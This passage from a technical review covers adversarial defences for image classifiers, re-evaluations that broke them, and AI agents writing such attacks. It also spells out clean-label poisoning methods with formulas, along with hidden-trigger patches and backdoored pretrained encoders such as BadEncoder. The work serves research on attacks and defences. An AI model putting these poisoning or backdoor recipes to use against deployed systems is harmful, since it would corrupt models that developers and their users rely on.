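### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

A more recent case involves a fine-tuned backbone. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, presents a defence for a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. It requires no adversarial training and only one pass through the network per image. It works as follows:

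1. Make copies of the image at several resolutions by shrinking it, adding noise, enlarging it and adding noise again. Randomly vary the position, contrast and colours, then feed all the copies to the network together.
2. Attach a linear head to each of several layers inside the network, so that every one of these layers produces its own class scores.
3. Combine the scores with a rule called CrossMax. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score. From each class's results, subtract the highest value that class has at any layer. Then take the third-highest value for each class and predict the class where it is largest.

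To see what CrossMax is for, suppose three layers score a picture of a cat, an attack has badly fooled layer 3, and the rule takes the second-highest value instead of the third-highest.

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 20 |

A plain average gives 3 for cat and 8.7 for dog, so it wrongly predicts dog. CrossMax first turns the rows into (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−20, 0). The highest value in each column is already 0, so the next subtraction changes nothing. CrossMax then takes the second-highest value in each column, 0 for cat and −1 for dog, and predicts cat. This prevents a single layer from overriding the others, however extreme its scores.

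The same rule also masks the gradient. In the example, the −1 comes from layer 2 alone, so the gradient contains no information about layers 1 and 3. When a step changes the order of the values, the result comes from a different layer and the gradient changes abruptly. With a plain average, every layer contributes to every step.

The defence's designers claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, in tests that included AutoAttack. Its gradients also made visual sense. When an attack with no limit on perturbation size started from a blank image and targeted "cat", it produced cat-like features, as often happens with robust models.

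In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its designers' released code and checked for masking before building an attack. They plotted the loss around an image and found it full of spikes. Turning off the randomness removed most of the spikes, and averaging over many random draws smoothed the overall shape of the loss.

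They also ran a test that Zimmermann and colleagues devised in 2022, which checks whether an attack can find adversarial examples that are known to exist. The tester replaces the model's final layer with one trained so that every test image has an adversarial example within the budget, then runs the original attack. A sound attack should succeed on nearly all the images. The attack from the defence's own evaluation succeeded on only 60% of them, so its failures on the real model were poor evidence of robustness.

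Zhang and colleagues then improved the attack in stages. The table shows accuracy at ε = 8/255, and each row from the fourth onwards builds on the one above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + computed on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
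| + further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD probably beat AutoAttack because it took 500 steps. Each step uses a new random draw, so errors in individual gradients partly cancel out.

Zhang and colleagues improved the attack most by replacing CrossMax with an average, running PGD on that version and then testing the resulting images on the real defence. The two versions share all their weights, so most images that fool several layers at once fool both. If CrossMax had provided real robustness, these images should have failed against it.

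Averaging gradients lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by another five points. The final tuning used up to 400 steps with up to 100 random draws each, or up to 40,000 gradients per image. It also replaced the usual loss with a hinge loss, which depends on the gap between class scores and doesn't flatten out when the model is very confident. Because this stage included more averaging, the table understates the effect of averaging.

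Schlarmann, Croce and Hein had meanwhile attacked the defence separately, and the paper includes their results. They used APGD, one of AutoAttack's components, but computed it on the version without CrossMax and averaged over 100 draws. This cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 16.4%, compared with 61.8% under standard AutoAttack. Further changes lowered it to 13.8%, close to the other group's result.

All these scores come from only 100 test images, so a score of 11% could plausibly reflect a true accuracy anywhere from 6% to 19%. The sample is too small to rank the two final attacks but large enough to show that 61.8% was far too high. The adversarially trained model that Athalye and colleagues tested kept 47% accuracy at about the same perturbation budget.

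The first version of this re-evaluation, from November 2024, reported accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack had exceeded its limit of 8/255 on changes to the image. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The largest change was about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and it could have reached 160/255 after twenty. The attackers acknowledged and corrected the mistake. Their new attack saves the finished images to disk, and a separate program tests them against the original defence and data.

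Fort maintains that the defence has some real robustness. He reports a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that combines all 54 layers. This doesn't conflict with the 13.8% for the released code. He also argues that some successful attacks change what the picture shows. When he showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, most people agreed with the model that a house was a road and the sea was a mountain.

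The objection would be fair if it applied to most of the failures, but two images can't show how common such cases are. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations were recognisable, such as one that made a cat look more like a dog. They also point out that an earlier defence, ME-Net, had gradients that made visual sense but was still only slightly robust.

### Defences that act at test time

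Many recent defences protect CLIP while it is in use instead of retraining it. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) noticed in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* that adding weak random noise moved the features of images made with PGD less than those of ordinary images. Their defence adds noise of up to 4/255 to each image. If the features move by less than 20% of their length, it runs two steps of PGD on the image to push the features away from where they were.

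"The Odds are Odd" had relied on the opposite pattern, that adversarial images are less stable under noise. Both patterns describe the images that certain attacks happen to produce. An attacker who knows about the check can add a term to the loss that makes the altered image respond to noise like an ordinary one.

Tests of these defences usually assume that the attacker has CLIP's weights but does not know about the defence. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports a gain of 52 percentage points in robust accuracy under this assumption, at ε = 1/255.

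*T-VSS* (Jang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tests three defences against both kinds of attacker. Each defence makes a small adjustment for every image. R-TPT adjusts CLIP's text prompts, TTP adds an adjustable border to the image, and T-VSS, the paper's own method, corrects the image's features. T-VSS makes 63 randomly altered copies of the image, finds the few directions in which their features differ most from the original's, and moves the features along those directions until the predictions become more confident.

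The unaware attacker ran PGD on plain CLIP. The aware attacker computed gradients through the random copies and the adjustment.

| Backbone and ε | Defence | Flowers, unaware | Flowers, aware | Textures, unaware | Textures, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, 4/255 | R-TPT | 44.6% | 0.0% | 32.8% | 2.1% |
| ViT-B/16, 4/255 | TTP | 47.2% | 0.9% | 36.0% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16, 4/255 | T-VSS | 50.6% | 4.0% | 37.4% | 7.2% |
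| ResNet-50, 1/255 | R-TPT | 51.9% | 25.8% | 33.5% | 23.1% |
| ResNet-50, 1/255 | TTP | 35.2% | 1.5% | 25.9% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-50, 1/255 | T-VSS | 54.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% | 26.7% |

None of the defences on the vision transformer withstood attacks designed around them. When AutoAttack was run without accounting for the defence, T-VSS still scored 45.1% on the flowers dataset, which hid the weakness.

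The ResNet-50 scores look better, but the attack budget was a quarter as large. The aware attacker also used one random draw of the 63 copies for each gradient, whereas Zhang and colleagues averaged up to 100 draws. If the attack kept the settings of the paper's main test, it took seven steps on ResNet-50, compared with 100 on the transformer. A stronger attack might well lower these scores.

Jang and colleagues' results also show how the choice of attack affects a fine-tuned model's score. TeCoA, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial examples, has an average robust accuracy over eight datasets of 32.2% in one table and 12.3% in another, with the same backbone, datasets and ε. The scores probably differ because the first attack used the original CLIP's weights and the second used TeCoA's own. An attack based on the original weights would miss many of the fine-tuned model's weaknesses.

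Some designers report that their defence withstood an adaptive attack. *ATAC* (2025), which corrects CLIP's features using altered copies of the image, reports some robustness to such attacks. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) reports that its defence, DBD, achieved 94.24% accuracy on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, in one test that combined BPDA and EOT.

There is reason to doubt DBD's scores. In Jang and colleagues' test with an attacker unaware of the defence, DBD was 90.4% accurate on clean Caltech101 images and 98.8% on attacked ones. The 98.8% can't be DBD's true robust accuracy, because an attacker could have caused more errors by leaving every image unchanged (9.6%) than PGD did (1.2%).

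The paper's title suggests how this can happen. PGD uses the correct label to push the features away from the right class, so the direction of the push reveals that class, and DBD recovers it. T-VSS shows a smaller effect of the same kind, with 18.0% accuracy on clean aircraft images and 20.3% on attacked ones. To avoid this, an attacker could push the features towards a particular wrong class, or match the features of another image as Tramèr and colleagues did.

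### Attacks written by AI systems

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could write them. They collected the original, often messy research code for 51 implementations of published defences, and added 24 simplified defences from a course on the subject. An AI agent received the code and 1,000 images to attack. A defence counted as broken if the attack reduced its accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images.

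The agent had to get the defence running, make it differentiable, check that a single gradient step did damage, and then build a full PGD attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the 51 published defences, completed these four steps for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of them, respectively. It failed most often at the first step, because it couldn't turn the defence's code into a working function from image to prediction. When gradients existed but didn't help the attack, no model found the cause and fixed it. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow.

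AI agents quickly got better at breaking defences. The July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the published defences and 79% of the course exercises. A combination of several agents broke 37% and 87%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are lower limits on what AI can do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents invented attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods against language models, though it doesn't cover image classifiers.

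The benchmark includes some defences that researchers had already published attacks on, so a model might have learned those attacks in training, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help much. Carlini and colleagues also warn that some implementations may be simpler than the original defence, so breaking one doesn't prove that the original can be broken.

These results are consistent with Tramèr and colleagues' finding that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, because an agent that reads code and revises its attack isn't following a fixed recipe. But they undermine the conclusion that a human expert has to design each attack. The early agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a defence's designer could afford to run several before publishing.

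### When an adaptive attack fails

To show that a defence works, a designer would have to rule out every attack, and a failed adaptive attack rules out only one. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, although all but a few had come with an adaptive evaluation and the designers had made a reasonable effort by the standards of the time.

The absence of warning signs of masking, such as a single-step attack beating PGD, doesn't prove that gradients are sound either. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have come to treat it as proof, although the list of signs doesn't cover every form of masking. The test with planted adversarial examples is more informative because it measures the attack itself, but it shows only that the attack can find the planted examples. Those on the real model may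 be harder to find.

A certified bound proves that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, even one designed around the defence. One approach follows the whole range of permitted pixel values through the network, layer by layer, and calculates the smallest lead the correct class's score could have over any other. If that lead is positive, no attack within the range can change the prediction. The ranges widen at each layer, so for a large pretrained backbone the bound is often too loose to prove anything.

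Randomised smoothing scales better. It classifies many noisy copies of an image, often 1,000 or more, and returns the most common answer. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the winning class would receive a share p of all possible noisy predictions, no change to the image with an ℓ2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The service can only estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

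With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58, which is small for a large image. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image by 1/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 1.52, well outside the certified limit. The certificate covers every change only up to about 0.4/255 per value, less than half a brightness level. For a CIFAR image, which has only 3,072 values, the same R covers changes up to about 2.7/255 per value.

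Certificates also don't cover changes beyond their limit, which attackers can exploit. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack on certified defences. The attack makes large but smooth changes that are hard to notice, and these can lead the defence to certify the wrong class. The theorem still holds, because the altered image lies outside the certified region around the original.

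## Poisoned fine-tuning data

A poisoning attacker corrupts the model by planting altered images where a developer will collect fine-tuning data, and may then never need to alter a test image. Certificates like the one from randomised smoothing don't cover this attack, because they apply only to changes made to a test image after the model is trained.

### Why PGD on clean images finds nothing

In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks one photograph, called the target, and wants the fine-tuned model to put it in a particular wrong class without any change to the photograph. This mistake affects PGD test scores only if the target is among the test images, and even then one extra mistake in 10,000 images lowers accuracy by just 0.01 percentage points.

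Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, ran 1,099 such attacks, each with a different target. All of them succeeded, and test accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. They also point out that a poison image resembles an adversarial example with its correct label, so training on it is a little like adversarial training. A poisoned model could therefore do slightly better under PGD than a clean one.

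Other poisoning attacks try to lower accuracy on all images. Steinhardt and colleagues reported in 2017 that altering 3% of the training data could cut accuracy by 11% even when the developer used strong defences. An attacker can do this by choosing bad weights and then crafting training images that lead the model towards them. Lu, Yang and colleagues extended attacks on overall accuracy to pretrained backbones in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024). If the backbone is frozen, the attack can damage only the head, and retraining the head on clean data repairs it. A developer can also see the loss of accuracy on trusted test images, which wouldn't reveal a targeted attack.

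### Feature collision

The attack by Shafahi and colleagues needs a target t and a base image b from the class the attacker wants the model to predict. Suppose t shows a fish and b shows a dog. The attacker looks for the poison image p that minimises

‖g(p) − g(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

where g is the public backbone. The first term gives p the features of the fish, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog. The number β sets the balance between them. Anyone who labels p will call it a dog, which is correct, so the attacker doesn't need to control the labels.

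The search starts at p = b and repeats two steps:

1. Take a small step of size λ that brings the features closer to the target's: p̂ = p − λ∇‖g(p) − g(t)‖².
2. Pull the result back towards the base image: p = (p̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ).

The second step is a weighted average. If λβ is 0.25, for example, it keeps 80% of p̂ and mixes in 20% of b. In Lei and colleagues' attack on public encoders, the attacker also gives one image the features of another, but submits the result as a test image instead of adding it to the training set.

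To see why this changes the target's label, let s(z) = w·z + c be the head's score for "dog" minus its score for "fish" when the features are z. The developer trains the head on p with the label "dog", so s(g(p)) becomes some positive number m. For the target,

s(g(t)) = m + w·(g(t) − g(p)) ≥ m − ‖w‖ · ‖g(t) − g(p)‖

This is positive whenever the two feature vectors are closer together than m/‖w‖, the poison's distance from the decision boundary. If the poison is 0.5 units from the boundary and 0.2 units from the target, the target must be on the "dog" side too.

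The argument assumes that the head learns the poison's label even though the poison's features lie among those of fish. Shafahi and colleagues' experiment made this almost certain. A linear head with at least as many features as training images can normally fit any set of labels, and theirs had 2,048 features from a frozen InceptionV3 backbone and only 1,801 training images, including the poison. Adding the poison rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, and the model's median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%. The attack still succeeded every time with changes to each pixel value limited to 2/255.

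The attack is guaranteed to work only when the number of fine-tuning images is no more than roughly the number of features, which means about 768 images for ViT-Base. According to the paper's appendix, more classes make the attack easier because they add weights to the head, but each class also adds conditions that the weights have to meet, so the limit stays the same. The attack can work on larger sets, though success then depends on the data. In a test with three classes and 2,700 clean images, it worked for all 100 targets.

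### What full fine-tuning changes

With a frozen public backbone, the attacker can compute g(p) and g(t) in advance, and training won't change them. Full fine-tuning gives the model another way to fit the poison, by changing g until p has the features of a dog again. The target can then still be classified as a fish. Shafahi and colleagues observed this in a small AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10. The decision boundary hardly moved, the poison's features returned to their own class, and the attack failed.

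One attack used 50 poisons made from different base images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in at 30% opacity. This made it hard for the network to separate the target from all 50, and it labeled a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. Attacks on airplanes succeeded 53% of the time for random targets and 70% for the ones the model was least sure of. However, the blending can shift a pixel value by up to 0.3, or about 76/255, which is a large change that a person may notice.

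### Surrounding the target

A poison that matches the target's features in one backbone may not match them in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore place several poisons around the target instead of on top of it. Their convex polytope attack looks for k poisons such that

g(t) = c₁g(p₁) + … + cₖg(pₖ)

where no coefficient is negative and they add up to 1. Because the coefficients add up to 1, the target's score difference s(g(t)) is the same weighted average of the poisons' score differences. If the head labels every poison "dog", all of those are positive, so the average is positive and the target is a "dog" as well. This works even if no single poison is close to the target.

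Zhu and colleagues added five poisoned images to a fine-tuning set of 500 to make the model label a frog as a ship. They computed the poisons on 18 surrogate models, without using the target model's weights. With frozen backbones, the attack succeeded about half the time or more against most models, while feature collision never reached 50%. With full fine-tuning, it almost always failed until they made the poisons' features surround the target's at several layers of the network at once. The success rate then rose above 60% for models with the same architectures as the surrogates, but stayed low for GoogLeNet, whose design is quite different from theirs.

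The optimisation can stop once the target is just inside the ring of poisons, so the target often ends up near the edge, where a slightly different backbone can leave it outside. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) fixes every coefficient at 1/k, which pulls the target to the centre and removes the slowest part of the computation. With ten poisons, the attack succeeded 57.75% of the time and took seven minutes, compared with 51.25% and 603 minutes for the older method. Under full fine-tuning, the best version's success rate was 27 percentage points higher than the older method's.

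These success rates depend on the surrogates' training data. When the surrogates shared no training images with the target model's backbone, both attacks succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time.

Aghakhani and colleagues also found that attacks usually failed because the fine-tuning set contained genuine images of the target's class with very similar features, which outweighed the poisons. Allowing pixel changes larger than 0.05 therefore helped little, but adding poisons raised the success rate from 28% with three to 57.75% with ten.

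An attacker may not know which photograph the model will see. In a test with cars photographed from all sides, Aghakhani and colleagues aimed five poisons at the average features of five photographs of the same car. The attack worked on 49.56% of photographs from other angles, over 16 percentage points more than with a single photograph.

Geiping and colleagues introduced gradient matching in 2020 under the name Witches' Brew. It is meant for models whose features keep changing during training. The attacker alters the poisoned images so that the training step they cause points in the same direction as a step that would teach the model the wrong label for the target image. The poisoned images and the target don't need to have similar features.

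### The same attacks under equal conditions

Researchers tested each of these attacks in its own experimental setup, often one that favoured the attack. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the original experiments and changed one condition at a time. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time in a setup close to the original. The success rate fell to 4% with a ResNet-18 in place of the AlexNet, to 7% with a limit of 8/255 on pixel changes, and to 7% when they mirrored the target image. They also found that the earlier "transfer learning" experiments had fine-tuned models on all or part of the dataset used for pretraining.

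Their benchmark avoids this overlap. For CIFAR-10, the backbone is trained on CIFAR-100 and stays frozen while a linear head trains on 2,500 images, of which 25 are poisons. For TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the backbone is trained on half the classes and the head on the other half, with 250 poisons. The benchmark also tests models trained from scratch, with 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 and 250 for TinyImageNet. Pixel changes may not exceed 8/255. The table shows how often each attack produced the chosen wrong class. "Known" means the attacker had the backbone's weights, and "other" means the developer used a different backbone.

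| Attack | CIFAR-10, known | CIFAR-10, other | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, known | TinyImageNet, other | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |
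| Hidden trigger | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

Most figures come from 100 trials, but those for TinyImageNet models trained from scratch come from 25. The paper's appendix gives lower CIFAR-10 rates for feature collision (16%) and convex polytope (24%) when the attacker knows the model's weights, and doesn't explain the difference.

The attacker's access to the backbone's weights matters far more than any other factor in the table. When Aghakhani and colleagues tested the same bullseye poisons on a ResNet-18 with different weights, success fell from 85% to 10%, so knowing the architecture was not enough. When a developer trains a head on a well-known public backbone, the attacker can get the weights that the strongest attack needs.

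Even the modest rates for other backbones overstate the attack's effect, because the two CIFAR-10 models in that column misclassify about 23% of images without any attack. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, a random image would land in the attacker's chosen class about 2.5% of the time anyway.

An attacker who doesn't know the backbone can compensate by using several surrogates and many more poisons. Feature-collision poisons computed on several architectures succeeded 69% of the time against other backbones when the attacker used 250 of them. But the benchmark has only 250 training images per class, so the attacker altered every image of one class.

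The standard 25 poisons make up 10% of a class, a share that one website might be able to supply. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and found that the most common source provided between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. In a dataset with 1,000 classes, though, 10% of one class is only 0.01% of the data, much less than these experiments allow.

The benchmark doesn't cover full fine-tuning, which falls between a frozen backbone and training from scratch. The evidence on full fine-tuning comes from smaller tests by Shafahi, Zhu, Aghakhani and their colleagues, all on convolutional networks pretrained on CIFAR-10. None tested LoRA, adapters or vision transformers, so we don't know whether changing a small share of the weights is enough to separate a poison from its target.

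### Hidden triggers

The attack in the last row of the table, which Saha and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses feature collision to plant a backdoor. The attacker pastes a small patch onto an image from class A, then makes poison images that look like class B but have the features of the patched image. The patch never appears in the training data, so an inspector can't find it there. After fine-tuning, the attacker can paste the patch onto other images from class A, and the model should label them B.

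Unlike feature collision, this attack works on many images, but the attacker must alter them at test time. PGD would miss it because a patch changes a few pixels by far more than a small ε allows.

In practice, the attack is fragile. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced it on CIFAR-10 with 800 poisoned images and a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, which covers 6% of the image, and it succeeded 69% of the time. Success fell to 20% with a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, and to 18% with the larger patch on a ResNet-18. Other backdoor attacks hide the behaviour in the pretrained weights, so they don't need to change the developer's data.

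### Some images are much easier to target

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, question the use of average success rates. They used gradient matching to try to make models misclassify 100 CIFAR-10 airplane images as each of the nine other classes, with eight training runs per image-class pair. They trained the models from scratch on data in which 1% of the images were poisoned. The attack succeeded 78.9% of the time on average, but few pairs had a rate close to that. It worked in all eight runs for 58.7% of pairs and in less than 40% of runs for 17.4%.

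Xu and colleagues suspected that easily classified images are hard to poison. To measure how easy each test image was to classify, they trained 100 clean models for 40 epochs each and recorded how often the models classified it correctly over those 4,000 checks. They call this share ergodic prediction accuracy. Attacks on the 50 airplane images with the highest share succeeded 47.3% of the time, compared with 93.8% for the 50 with the lowest.

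The frozen-backbone results are more relevant to fine-tuning. They are also easier to interpret, because Xu and colleagues used only targets that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training.

| Attack | Easiest images to classify | Hardest images to classify |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Bullseye polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |

Comparing the two extremes overstates how useful the measure is. For 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with success was −0.51 for bullseye polytope and −0.14 for gradient matching, which accounts for about 26% and 2% of the variation. The pattern sometimes reversed on TinyImageNet. In one test, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of the easiest images and 25% of the hardest. Xu and colleagues think this happened because their models had too few images per class to learn the dataset well.

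They also propose a measure that takes less computation and needs only the trained weights. It takes the gradient that would teach the model a wrong label for an image, and finds the smallest single step along it that changes the prediction. A small step suggests that the wrong label is easy to cause. For eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the step was smaller for the wrong label that was easiest to cause than for the one that was hardest.

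Raising the share of poisons from 1% to 5% increased the success rate on ten of the most resistant images only from 64% to 73%. For ten vulnerable images, a 0.1% share was enough for a 70% success rate. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers give the most vulnerable images extra protection, for example by inspecting them or checking whether several models agree on them. This works only for images the developer already has, and an attacker may choose one the developer has never seen.

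### Filtering the data

Checking training images by eye is not a reliable defence. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had altered pixels and correct labels.

Automatic filters can use the features instead. A poison labelled "ship" that has the features of a frog will have frogs as its neighbours. For each training image, Deep k-NN, a defence by Peri and colleagues (2020), finds the k others with the most similar features and discards the image if its label isn't the most common one among them. Aghakhani and colleagues tested it on five bullseye poisons in a set of 500 images. With k = 10, it cut the attack's success rate from 42.5% to zero but also discarded about 21 clean images. With k = 1, the success rate was still 20.5%.

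The right k depends on the number of poisons, which the developer doesn't know. Poisons for the same target have similar features and the same label, so they can outvote the clean images around them. In these tests, k had to be about twice the number of poisons. The filter is also less effective when the target belongs to none of the model's classes, because no correctly labelled images of the same kind are nearby. When the attacker wanted pictures of flowers labelled as ships, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time with k = 50. Stopping it required a k above 150, which also removed 45 clean images.

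A simpler filter removes the images in each class that are furthest from the class's average features. With 25 poisons, removing 40% of the dataset this way lowered the attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%. The poisons had become a larger share of the remaining images and had shifted the class average towards their own features.

SAGE, the defence by Han and colleagues, starts from a few images that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. In the main CIFAR-10 tests there were 22 of them, two clean images from each class and two poisons. A separate network trained on CIFAR-100 turns every image into features. For each unchecked image x, SAGE computes

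Σ exp(τ · cos(x, v)) over the verified poisons ÷ Σ exp(τ · cos(x, v)) over all verified images

where cos(x, v) is the cosine similarity between the features of x and those of a verified image v, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. It discards x if the result is at least 0.5.

Suppose an image is equally similar to all 20 clean examples and equally similar to both poisons. Because the clean examples outnumber the poisons ten to one, SAGE discards the image only if it is more similar to the poisons than to the clean examples by at least ln(10)/τ. The paper gives τ as 13.0 in one table and 3.5 in another for what appears to be the same network. The required difference is 0.18 with the first value and 0.65 with the second, so anyone who reuses the method should check τ.

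The next table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons among 50,000 training images and pixel changes of up to 16/255. EPIC drops images whose effect on training is unlike that of other images. Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean and, in these results, discards the 1,000 lowest-ranked.

| Defence | Bullseye success | Poisons found | Images removed | Gradient matching success | Poisons found | Images removed |
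|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | – | 95% | – | – |
| SAGE | 0% | 496 | 832 | 5% | 480 | 897 |
| Deep k-NN | 0% | 176 | 363 | 10% | 39 | 225 |
| EPIC | 15% | 481 | 9,237 | 5% | 60 | 20,174 |
| Meta-Sift | 35% | 84 | 1,000 | 40% | 51 | 1,000 |

SAGE clearly finds more poisons while discarding few clean images. The success rates are less certain because each comes from 20 trials. Zero successes in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

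A more serious problem is that the success rates for gradient matching may overstate how well the filters work. Deep k-NN found only 39 of the 500 poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 10%. Ordinary accuracy also fell, from 94.9% to 90.1%, although the filter had removed less than half a percent of the training images. SAGE shows a similar loss of accuracy, and EPIC loses only about two points more after discarding 40% of the data. The most likely explanation is that Han and colleagues trained the defended models differently from the undefended ones. If so, that difference may have stopped many of the attacks.

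SAGE was also less effective in harder tests. On TinyImageNet, it found about half of the poisons and reduced the number of successful bullseye attacks from six to two in 20 trials. Against one backdoor attack that used poisoned training images, it lowered the success rate from 94% to 46%.

SAGE needs two confirmed poisons, which may be the main obstacle to using it. If 1% of the images are poisons, an expert who recognises every one would have to inspect about 200 images on average to find two. An inspector who misses 86% of them, as the professional annotators did, would have to inspect about 1,400. Han and colleagues didn't test what happens when a poison ends up among the images confirmed as clean.

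They also didn't test attackers who know about SAGE, and Aghakhani and colleagues left out the same test for Deep k-NN. SAGE works because the poisons resemble each other. Han and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use more varied but individually less effective poisons, so that two known poisons would reveal little about the others.

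## Backdoors planted in the pretrained backbone

A developer who checks every training image can still end up with a backdoored classifier, because the backdoor may already be in the downloaded backbone. An attacker can take a clean public backbone, train it a little further so that it reacts to a trigger, and publish it as an ordinary pretrained model. The developer then adds a head and trains on clean data that the attacker never sees or alters.

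### How a new head inherits the backdoor

The best-known attack of this kind is BadEncoder, which Jia, Liu and Gong presented in 2022. The attacker needs the clean backbone g, some unlabelled images, a trigger such as a small white square, and a reference image r. The reference shows the class that the later classifier should predict, for example a truck. The attacker copies g and trains the copy, g′, to minimise

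L = − mean cos( g′(x ⊕ t), g′(r) ) − λ₁ · cos( g′(r), g(r) ) − λ₂ · mean cos( g′(x), g(x) )

where x ⊕ t is an image x with the trigger t pasted on, the means run over the attacker's images, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. Each cosine has its own job:

- cos( g′(x ⊕ t), g′(r) ) is high when images with the trigger get the features of the truck.
- cos( g′(r), g(r) ) keeps the truck's own features in place. Otherwise, training could bring the two together by moving the truck's features somewhere that no longer means "truck".
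- cos( g′(x), g(x) ) keeps the features of clean images as they were.

The developer then trains a head on clean images, and the head learns that features like g(r) belong to trucks. If someone later pastes the trigger onto an image of a dog, the head receives almost the same features and predicts "truck". Training doesn't correct this, because none of the clean images carries the trigger. If the developer's task has no truck class, images with the trigger will still tend to land in one class, but the attacker can't choose which.

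Feature collision also gives one image the features of another, but the attacker has to optimise each poison separately. Changing the backbone lets a single pattern work on almost any image. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, measured how much changing the backbone strengthens the attack, using a CLIP encoder and a trigger that changes no pixel value by more than 8/255. A pattern optimised against the unmodified encoder raised the cosine similarity between the features of altered images and those of a target picture from 0.29 to 0.56, and the attack succeeded on 10% to 53% of images, depending on the dataset. With their backdoored encoder, BadVision, the similarity was 0.85 and the attack succeeded every time. The attack took about eight hours and 5,000 images.

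### Why clean accuracy and PGD miss it

The last term of BadEncoder's loss is meant to preserve clean accuracy. BadVision has a similar term, and its backdoored encoder's features for clean images had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the original encoder's. Liu and Zhang built LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, on the backdoored encoder. Its benchmark scores on clean images fell by an average of only 1.4 points.

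As with hidden-trigger patches, a PGD test with a small ε can't reproduce a white square. A trigger of 8/255 would fit inside a larger budget, but the PGD score would still be little help in detecting a backdoor. Li and colleagues found that undefended models with no backdoor already fail on most images at 1/255, so a low score doesn't indicate tampering. PGD also computes a separate perturbation for each image, whereas the distinguishing feature of a backdoor is that one pattern works on nearly all of them.

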